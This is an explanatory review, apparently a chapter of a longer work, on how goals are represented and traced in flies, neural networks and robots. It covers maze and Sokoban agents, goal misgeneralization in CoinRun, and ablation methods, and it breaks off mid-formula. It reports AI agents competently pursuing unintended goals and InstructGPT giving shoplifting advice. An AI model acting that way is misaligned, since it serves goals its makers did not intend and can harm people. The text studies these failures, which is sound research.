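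Cells called EPG neurons work as a compass. The most active ones form a bump that shifts along the row of cells as the fly turns. FC2 neurons have a similar bump. While the fly walks straight, both bumps stay roughly still, so either could represent the fly's heading or its goal. To separate the two, the researchers made the bar jump by 90 degrees, as if something had spun the fly round. The EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees, but the FC2 bump on average stayed where it was, and the fly then turned back to its old course.

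The researchers next made FC2 neurons sensitive to light and activated them with a laser, alternating between two spots expected to represent roughly opposite directions. The flies took up headings that differed by 166 degrees on average, while flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch. FC2 activity therefore influences a fly's heading, and researchers can also read the fly's goal from it.

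A third set, the 24 PFL3 neurons, compares the goal with the heading. Mussells Pires and colleagues modelled each cell's firing rate as

firing rate = f( cos(H − h) + d cos(G − g) )

where H is the fly's heading, G is its goal direction, h and g are the heading and goal direction that the cell prefers, and d is the relative strength of the goal signal. They took the curve f from recordings. The cells form twelve pairs, with preferred goal directions spaced evenly round the circle. One cell in each pair promotes left turns and the other promotes right turns. In the model of Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, the two types receive copies of the compass signal shifted by 67.5 degrees in opposite directions.

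Squaring can serve as a simple stand-in for f. Let e be the angle by which the fly faces to the right of its goal. The left-turn cells then total a constant plus a multiple of cos(e − 67.5°), and the right-turn cells total the same constant plus the same multiple of cos(e + 67.5°). Subtracting the left total from the right gives a steering signal proportional to −sin e. When the fly faces its goal, the signal is zero and the fly goes straight. When the fly faces 30 degrees to the right of its goal, the signal is negative and the fly turns left, and at 90 degrees the signal is twice as strong.

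But sin e is also zero at 180 degrees, so a fly facing directly away from its goal would get no signal to turn. Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn quickly in this position. They attribute this to another type of cell, PFL2, which is most active when the fly faces away from its goal. When they activated PFL2 cells artificially, the flies turned, but often in an unpredictable direction.

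Mussells Pires and colleagues also disabled some of the cells. They blew wind at the fly from a fixed direction for 30 seconds, and the fly turned into it. After the wind stopped, they made the bar jump by 180 degrees, and normal flies typically turned back towards where the wind had come from. Flies with silenced compass neurons still turned into the wind while it blew, but they couldn't find its direction afterwards. Disabling about ten of the 24 PFL3 neurons had a milder effect. Out of six wind directions, these flies could return to about one fewer than normal flies could, roughly as the model predicted.

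The flies' behaviour in the wind fits Brooks's hope, because they can turn to face the wind while it blows without remembering a direction. They do need a memory to return to that direction later. Even then, the FC2 signal is a single angle, not a map of the surroundings. It resembles the target in Allen's Pathplan module, which was an angle and a distance. The signal also shares control of the body with simpler reactions. According to *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, one of the neurons that carry steering commands out of the brain combines the goal-directed signal with signals from smell and temperature.

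No object lay in the direction the flies had chosen, so the FC2 bump did more than record where something was. It comes close to representing the direction a fly wants to go, although flies that were standing still when the laser came on were slower or less likely to turn.

The bump may not be where the fly stores its goal, however, because it sometimes drifted while the goal seemed to stay the same. Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that the memory could lie in the strengths of the connections to the FC2 neurons, or in a chemical signal inside them. When flies follow the edge of an odour plume, FC2 neurons signal the direction of the edge before the fly returns to it. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* proposes that the memory of that direction may also be a pattern of connection strengths. Recordings of the cells' activity alone would not reveal a goal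 stored in this way.

### Making coffee without a goal unit

Researchers can't usually stimulate single cells in people during everyday routines, so they study these routines mainly through the mistakes people make and through models that reproduce those mistakes. Many of these models contain a hierarchy of schemas, which are stored routines for familiar tasks. The schema for making coffee activates schemas for adding coffee, sugar and cream, and each of these activates single movements.

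In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), Botvinick and Plaut tried to get the same behaviour without the hierarchy. They trained a recurrent network to make coffee and tea. In this kind of network, some units receive their own previous activity as well as new input. At each step, the input specified which object the network was looking at and which it was holding, and the output was the next action. No unit stood for adding sugar or for a sweetened drink.

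The network kept track of what it was doing through a pattern of activity spread over its internal units. The pattern was nearly the same for adding sugar to tea as for adding sugar to coffee, because the movements are the same. The network needed the slight difference that remained once the sugar was in, because only coffee might still need cream.

Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the network's internal units. A little noise led to slips like those of distracted people, mostly where one subtask ended and another began. For instance, the network might put cream in the tea, leave out the sugar or add it twice. With more noise, the subtasks themselves broke up, and the errors resembled those of patients whose brain damage has left them unable to organize everyday actions. The pattern spread across these units therefore caused the actions to come in the right order, although no single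 unit stored the task.

The network also led to the prediction that interrupting people in the middle of a subtask should cause more slips than interrupting them at the end. The network's internal states for making tea and making coffee differ least in the middle, so the difference is easiest to lose there. Botvinick and Bylsma confirmed the prediction in an experiment where people made coffee repeatedly with frequent interruptions.

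In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) replied that such a network can't account for how flexible people are. Their own model has separate units for goals and schemas, and several schemas can serve the same goal. Suppose someone has always sweetened coffee with sugar from a packet and tea with sugar from a bowl, and one day there are no packets for the coffee. A model that stores the goal of sweetening the drink can switch to the bowl, because both schemas serve that goal. A network that has learned only sequences of actions may not represent the two methods as equivalent.

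Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, answered that their critics had mistaken superficial details of the model for fundamental theory. The interruption experiment doesn't resolve this dispute, because it tested how people lose their place in a routine, not how they change one. Other evidence favours Cooper and Shallice. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to new circumstances. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* lists the network's two main shortcomings as its failure to account for goal-directedness and its implausible way of learning.

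*The goal circuit model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2014) later combined the two approaches. In this model, learning gradually reduces the need for deliberate control, but such control can still intervene at any point. On this view, people depend on an explicit goal while they are learning or changing a routine, and much less once they have mastered it. Someone who looked for the goal only during a well-practised routine might not find it.

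### The cheese and the corner

Researchers can read and change every value inside an artificial network, so they can test it more directly than they can test a person. The maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied has 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Using three distances, the researchers could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they accounted for path length. The agent can't walk through walls, so the straight-line distance has no practical importance, but cheese that looks close seems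 to attract it more.

About halfway through the network, activity is arranged in 128 channels, each a grid that corresponds to the maze. The researchers found the eleven cheese channels by looking at pictures of this activity. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activity in them with activity from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry a little other information that affects it.

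The researchers raised values in these channels to redirect the agent to a chosen square, and measured success by the average probability of each step along the direct path there. Across all the squares of 13 by 13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. The edits worked less well the further the chosen square was from the route to the top right corner.

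The channels seem to represent where the cheese is but not how strongly the agent is drawn to it. When the researchers copied activity into them from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the agent ignored the location this activity represented, as it often ignores real cheese in such places. Even a perfect reading of the channels would therefore not show whether the agent would go to the cheese.

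Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese and calculated the difference. When they subtracted this difference, the agent became much less likely to head for the cheese and often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the difference had no effect. If the difference had represented how strongly the agent pursued cheese, adding it might have made the agent head for the cheese more often.

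They also made an edit for the corner, using the difference between two versions of a maze whose top right ends were at different heights. Adding this difference strengthened the network's attraction to the corner, which its trainers had not intended, but subtracting it didn't weaken the attraction.

### Plans in a network without a planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Researchers have used rewards alone to train a type of network called DRC to play it, without giving it a planner or a program that predicts the results of moves. The network nevertheless solves more puzzles if it gets extra time before its first move.

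Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside one of these networks. For each square, they trained one probe to predict which way a box would next leave it, and another to predict which direction the agent would next enter it from. The probes did far better when given the network's activity at that square than when given the picture of the board.

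Together, the decoded directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes seemed to drop a blocked route and form a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the decoded plan matched its later actions more closely.

To test whether the plan guided the network, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then edited its activity so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network solved the puzzle by the long route after these edits and after edits in random directions.

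| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe edit | Agent's route: random edit | Box's route: probe edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded in about a third of cases, which suggests that almost any disturbance can push a network off its usual route. But the probe edits did much better in every layer, so the network at least partly follows the decoded plan.

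Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes were unnecessary for a similar network because some of its channels store the plan directly. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that the network will push a box to the right when it reaches that square. When the researchers removed what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 channels that seemed unrelated to the path reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. Removing the memory of an equal number of path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

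Editing the channels also controlled the network better than editing along the directions that earlier probes had found. For the agent's own path, channel edits produced the intended move 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for probe edits. For the boxes' paths, the figures were closer, at 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also picked up channels that were merely correlated with the plan. Changing these channels had little effect.

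The researchers also worked out how the network builds its plans. Some connections start paths next to each box and target, and others extend them square by square. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere. When two routes for a box compete, each weakens the other until only one remains active. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions involved, both routes stayed active.

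The plan is thus easy to locate, but the goal is harder. A separate group of channels mainly represents where the targets are. None of the channels the researchers labeled represents a finished puzzle, though they couldn't label 21 others. The network seems to treat targets as worth reaching because of the connections that start a path there, which are the same in every puzzle. If so, its activity represents where a target is, but the goal of getting boxes there is built into its connections.

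The network usually behaves as if it prefers short routes, but it doesn't store that preference as a value either. In training, every move slightly reduced its reward, yet the values in the path channels don't reflect how long a path is. The network usually chooses a short route because that route links the box and the target before a longer one can. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. They argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and that its values differ from the training reward in a harmless way. The evidence for the internal planning is strong.

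### A language model's map

Arghal and colleagues looked for similar structures in GPT-OSS-20B. They trained probes to identify whether each square of a grid contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1 per cent of the squares correctly, while a probe made from a small neural network identified 75.7 per cent. The resulting map usually included the agent and the goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares as well and missed many walls.

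The model writes out some reasoning before it chooses a move, and this changes what probes can decode from it. The accuracy of the map fell from 75 per cent before the reasoning to 60 per cent after it, while a decoder's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning, when the decoder predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

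Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activity encodes from its surroundings towards the next move. The map may not have disappeared, though, because the probes read the activity at only a few points in the text, and the model still has access to the description of the grid and its own reasoning.

The decoded map might also explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, so the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map. This evidence is fairly weak, because a map that puts the goal a square or two away will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one (about 87 against 82.5 per cent).

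Researchers can read the map and the plans in GPT-OSS-20B, but it is not yet known whether these affect what the model does. In the Sokoban networks, changing one layer was enough to redirect the agent. In the language model, the researchers had to change every layer at once, either at the words that describe the grid or just before the answer. Changing every layer at the grid description is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model keeps its goal.

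Even a causal map would not explain the useless key. The probes had no label for keys, and their goal label marks only the square that the instructions call the goal. A model instructed to avoid that square would presumably represent the square's position too.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions don't fully override this association. One could test this by comparing the model's activity when a key opens a door with its activity when the same key is useless, then adding the difference to the model's activity or subtracting it. If the model stopped going for the key while probes still decoded the same location for every object, the edit would have changed the model's goal without changing its map.

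## What is goal misgeneralization when no goal is stored?

A language model that takes a detour to get a useless key and a robot that closes its gripper on a person's hand are both competently doing something their makers didn't want. Researchers now call many such faults goal misgeneralization, a name that became established through experiments with the simple video game CoinRun.

### The coin at the end of the level

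*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with levels they were not trained on. The player's character starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle is fatal, and the coin is the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ran by the coin and on to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, since agents received it only for getting the coin.

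An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often. In a rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost as much reward as when it could see the coin.

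To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall where the coin used to be or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. The agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the agent's behavior fits "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", neither of which is "get the coin".

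### Two definitions without an inner goal

Langosco and his co-authors first called goal misgeneralization "objective robustness failure" and took the current name from Rohin Shah. They define it as an agent keeping its skills in a changed environment but earning little reward there because it "appears to optimize a different reward". They make "appears to" precise by requiring that a description of the system as an agent fit its trajectory better than a description of it as a device.

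In a small gridworld, one system reliably went to where the goal had been during training, and the calculation gave it a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. Another system had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, and its probability was 0.067. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun the observer has to judge which goal fits the behavior.

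Shah and colleagues define a system's goal as a task that its behaviour can be viewed as doing well. A system misgeneralizes its goal if its behaviour in a new setting fits another goal but not the intended one. Unlike the earlier definition, theirs also requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well.

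In one example of goal misgeneralization, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though its observations included its own reward. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which was a failure of ability rather than goal misgeneralization.

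Neither definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to have an internal goal. Shah and colleagues say this explicitly. Langosco and colleagues use many possible reward functions in their calculation, but these are part of the observer's description of the agent's path, and the agent need not contain any of them.

A system that does store its goal can fail in the same way. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that books flights for Alice by scoring each one with weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her past choices and happens to find 1, −5 and 2. Both sets give the highest score to the same flights in the past examples, because each example included only one non-stop flight and both sets give stops a weight of −5.

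Suppose Alice is choosing between two non-stop flights, one by day at a cost of 4 and one by night at a cost of 8. Her weights score them −4 and −11, so she would fly by day. The assistant's weights score them 4 and 10, so it books the more expensive night flight. Anyone who opened the program could read the wrong goal and fix it by changing two numbers. The definitions put this assistant and the CoinRun agent in the same category, whether or not the CoinRun agent contains anything like these weights.

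Later descriptions are often looser. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes goal misgeneralization as what happens when an AI "learns a goal" that seems correct in training but later turns out to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin in CoinRun as its example of a model drawing the wrong general lesson from its training data. The first wording suggests there is a learned goal to look for, which the CoinRun results alone don't establish.

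*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines goal misgeneralization by behaviour and treats internally represented goals as a separate concept. It also gives a practical reason to distinguish wrong goals from failures of ability. Improving the world model that an agent plans with should reduce failures of ability, but it would also help an agent with a wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

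Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how low the reward has to be, and Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how well a system has to perform a task, so an agent that gets the coin in 59 per cent of levels isn't obviously a failure under either one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. An outcome worse than that baseline is harmful, and it is more catastrophic the closer its value is to that of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. By the no-deployment baseline, running past coins is harmless because nobody would have collected them anyway, but following the wrong bot from sphere to sphere is harmful because standing still would have avoided the penalties.

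### What training leaves open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls training ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. An agent trained this way may pursue the wrong goal in other situations. In CoinRun, a little variety in where the coin is placed removes the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and their agent learned to find them in any position.

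*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may not be enough to rule out the substitute. Suppose the score in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour only in a share α of training levels, the revealing ones. An agent that pursues the substitute loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each revealing level, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds a perfect agent, so any agent whose average score is within some small distance ε of the best has to be accepted. If α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can meet this standard.

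One proposed remedy is to train mostly on levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is largest. A second program searches for these levels. If the agent runs to the corner of a maze when the cheese is elsewhere, its regret there is high, so such mazes become more common in training. If the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, its average regret after deployment can't exceed ε, however common such mazes are by then.

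Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested for goal misgeneralization with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Ordinary training failed unless about 10 per cent of the levels separated the two goals, or about 1 per cent in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent. The best method worked in all three mazes at every share above zero tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

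But that method used an exact calculation of the best possible score, which is rarely available. When the best score was instead estimated from the agent's own past results, the method did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. The approach also requires that engineers can create the revealing levels and give the right reward in them.

Which of the possible goals an agent learns depends on what it learns most easily and on what it learned before. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents in a second stage, usually with a different object. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that never appeared in training.

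Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three-quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier test, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Which feature is stronger therefore seems to depend on details of the network and the objects, so assuming one in advance would be risky.

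Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage persisted through the second. They explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the goal object's value only until it reaches a fixed level. The table shows an invented example in which that level is 10, every feature starts at zero, and colour and shape share any increase equally.

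| After training on | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The second stage adds little because "red" already supplies half the value of a red cross. An agent trained on the diamond and then the cross would therefore choose a black diamond over a black cross, even though the cross earned the most recent rewards. In the full model, features also differ in how fast the agent learns to value them, and training on one can change the value of another.

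The full model has 57 fitted settings for a larger set of 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order has a real but fairly small effect. All the agents had the same type of network and did the same type of task. The feature values summarize what the agents did, and nobody has shown that the networks store them.

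*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another safeguard for agents that store explicit targets, an estimator inside the agent that can reject a bad target before the agent acts on it. Herbert's arm controller can't use this safeguard because it stores no description of a can for an estimator to check.

### Herbert's mistakes

Herbert didn't learn from rewards, so the definitions apply to it only by analogy. We can treat the way Connell chose and tested its modules as its training, and collecting soda cans as the intended goal.

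If GRAB closes Herbert's fingers on a person's hand and the person tries to shake free, the movement triggers the wrist switch and the fingers open. Connell built that response mainly so that the robot could put cans down.

The robot is meant to collect cans, so when it grips a hand as neatly as it would a can, it seems to be competently pursuing the wrong goal. But Shah and colleagues would also ask whether a quick adjustment could make the system succeed at the intended task. The beam detects only whether something is there, so no adjustment to GRAB could make it grip cans but not hands. The grip is therefore a failure of ability if the system in question is GRAB alone. For the whole robot, the answer depends on whether an engineer could easily use its laser scanner to prevent the grip.

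Langosco and colleagues' definition probably excludes the grip for a different reason. The rule "close when the beam is broken" is at least as simple as any goal and predicts the fingers' movement just as well, so the agent description has no advantage over the device description.

The routine that picks out cans by sight also mistakes one of the fingers in an inverted image of a hand for a can. Connell says the robot recovers by backing away until the finger no longer looks like a can. The robot only needs to lose sight of the shape that attracted it, though an onlooker might think Herbert had realized its mistake. If approaching the finger is treated as an attempt to collect cans, it is a failure of ability, because the robot has misidentified its target.

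Herbert also sometimes reaches into empty air. Its arm starts to search whenever the wheels have been still for a while, even if an obstacle has stopped the base and there is no can in front of the robot. If the goal is just to collect cans, this is neither a failure of ability nor pursuit of the wrong goal, because searching includes looking in places that turn out to be empty. If the goal is to reach only for cans the robot has already found, it is a failure of ability, because the wheel sensors can't detect why the base stopped.

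The verdicts change again if Herbert's goal is to collect anything that fits between its fingers.

| What Herbert does | Goal: collect soda cans | Goal: collect anything that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Grips a person's hand | Wrong end, competently pursued | No mistake |
| Approaches a finger that looks like a can | Failure of ability | No mistake |
| Backs away until the finger stops looking like a can | Correction of a mistake | Failure of ability |
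| Paws at empty air | Neither, just an unsuccessful search | Neither, just an unsuccessful search |

Under the broader goal, the robot's only fault with the finger is to back away from something it could have collected.

If we chose goals that match an agent's triggers exactly, such as "search whenever the wheels are still", nothing it did would count as a mistake. Alexander's robot would be perfect at shooting whatever its camera registers as blue. Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring the goal to be a non-trivial task that the system performs almost as well as possible. "Get to the end of the level" qualifies because the CoinRun agent has to get past obstacles in arrangements it has never met. "Search whenever the wheels are still" does not qualify because it only repeats the agent's rule. There is no sharp line between the two, and "grip whatever comes between the fingers"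 is somewhere in the middle.

### Parent or painted stick?

Animals make similar mistakes. A herring gull has a red spot near the tip of its bill, and its chicks beg for food by pecking there. The zoologist Niko Tinbergen found that chicks will also beg from other pointed objects with a red spot, such as a painted stick.

If the target of a behaviour is whatever sets it off, no animal or machine can ever make a mistake, because any apparent mistake can be added to the target. A chick that begs from a painted stick seems to have mistaken it for a parent, but under this definition its target is "a parent or a painted stick", since both set off begging. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or". In the same way, Herbert's target becomes "a can or a hand", and the CoinRun agent's becomes "the end of the level, with or without a coin".

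One reply is based on selection history. Earlier chicks that begged this way survived because their parents fed them, and no stick ever fed them, so begging is for getting food from parents. The other reply is based on the designer's intention, and it suits Herbert.

Both replies apply to a trained network, because it has both a training history and designers. In CoinRun, both imply that running past the coin is a mistake, since moving right earned a reward only because it led to the coin, and the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin. This gives us a standard for judging the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent ever aimed at the coin. Training strengthened whatever led to rewarded moves, and a tendency to move right led to them in every training level.

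One agent was trained to reach a yellow line. Every object that earned it a reward was both yellow and a line, so its training history does not favour one feature over the other. Langosco and colleagues therefore call its later choice of a yellow gem goal misgeneralization only if its designers meant it to collect lines.

The two replies may also conflict. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, on people's judgements of its answers to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspect that it had seen few harmful questions in training, so informative answers had nearly always been harmless. But OpenAI had told these judges to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred answers like this one. If so, the advice was a mistake judged by what OpenAI wanted, but not by what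 its training rewarded.

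## Can a goal or a failure be traced to particular parts?

When a system does the wrong thing, people usually want to know which part caused it. One way to find out is ablation, which means removing or silencing a part. If a behaviour then stops, that part seems responsible for it. This reasoning works when each part does a separate job, but not when parts overlap or depend on each other.

Suppose a robot has two modules and keeps blocking a doorway. In one version of the robot, either module is enough to cause the blocking. Removing one changes nothing because the other still works, so someone who tests one module at a time will conclude that both are irrelevant. In another version, the robot blocks the doorway only when both modules are working. Removing either one stops the blocking, so each seems fully responsible. Some of Herbert's modules depended on each other in this second way. Herbert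 couldn't bring in a can without both GRAB to close the fingers and HOME to pull in the arm.

A part can also be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, describe how Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. Without certain transistors, the processor could not start a particular game. But those transistors performed simple functions that were not specific to any one game, and Jonas and Kording called the results "grossly misleading".

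### Sharing out the credit

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the result of a joint effort fairly among the participants. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* applies it to ablation by treating the parts of a system as players in a game. The calculation starts with no working parts and adds them one at a time. A part's Shapley value is the average change it makes when it joins, over all possible orders:

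Shapley value of a part = average over all orders of [ v(earlier parts + this part) − v(earlier parts) ]

Here v measures the system's performance when only the listed parts are working. For the robot, let v be 1 if it blocks the doorway and 0 if it doesn't.

| Version of the robot | A joins first | B joins first | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either module is enough | A adds 1, B adds 0 | B adds 1, A adds 0 | ½ each |
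| The habit requires both | A adds 0, B adds 1 | B adds 0, A adds 1 | ½ each |

The shares now add up to the whole effect in both versions, whereas the credit from single ablations added up to zero in one version and twice the effect in the other. But because the shares are identical in both versions, an engineer can't use them to work out which repair is needed. Removing the habit means changing both modules if either can produce it alone, but only one if the habit requires both.

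To tell the difference, Fakhar and Hilgetag also take the value of two parts together and subtract the value each has when the other is missing. If either module is enough for the habit, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the modules overlap. If the habit requires both, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the modules achieve more together than separately.

### A neuron that seemed to do nothing

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single ablations with Shapley values in a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people.

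Removing neuron 0 hardly affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. This is puzzling because removing the neuron also removes that connection.

Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself keeps its activity low. When the researchers cut this self-connection, neuron 0 became so active that the network kept choosing to do nothing, and its score fell. When they also cut the link from the input neuron, the network played well again. Neuroscientists have seen similar recoveries in cats and people after a second brain lesion.

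Using Shapley values, the researchers ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons and traced its importance to its connection with itself. A network of 19 neurons has more than 500,000 combinations of working parts, so they estimated the values from 1,000 random orderings of the neurons. The ranking helped them choose which neurons to study, but they had to examine the neurons' activity to learn what was happening. The ranking could also mislead someone who wants to alter the intact network, because it averages over many networks with several parts missing, and removing only the top-ranked neuron from the intact network does almost nothing.

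*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applies the method on a larger scale, mapping each unit's contribution across thousands of outputs, such as the pixels of an image.

### Networks that make up for a missing part

Language models contain some parts that are interchangeable and others that work only together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds in GPT-2 small by combining two tests. The first test corrupts a single connection in a normal run. It detects connections that work only together but misses interchangeable ones. The second restores a single connection in a corrupted run. It detects interchangeable connections, because any one of them brings the behaviour back, but misses those that work only together.

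In one task, the model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The interchangeable connections almost always came from components with the same function, and the mutually dependent ones usually came from components with different functions. In a third group, the connections' effects added up. The proportions of the three groups depended on the search method, so they are weak evidence of how common each arrangement is in the model.

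Overlap was much more common in a model trained on data from single cells. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that removing three features at once had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects in 94.1 per cent of cases, and a larger effect in only 0.14 per cent. Most of the sets of three came from a single biological pathway, where one would expect overlap.

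Other parts of a network may also change what they do after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled its attention layers, which carry information between words, one at a time. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the lost score. They ask whether the layer that produces the answer in the intact model is responsible for it, or the layers that compensate.

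Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several families of models and found the same effect on ordinary text. The compensation was usually partial, varied widely from word to word, and sometimes exceeded the loss. Possibly 30 per cent of it came from a step that only rescales the model's activity. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain the rest.

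Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one mechanism does explain it, and that nothing switches on when a part disappears. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the core's signal by degrees, from full strength (λ = 1) through zero to its opposite (λ = −1), and measured how much later components contributed to the correct answer:

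contribution = own + γλ

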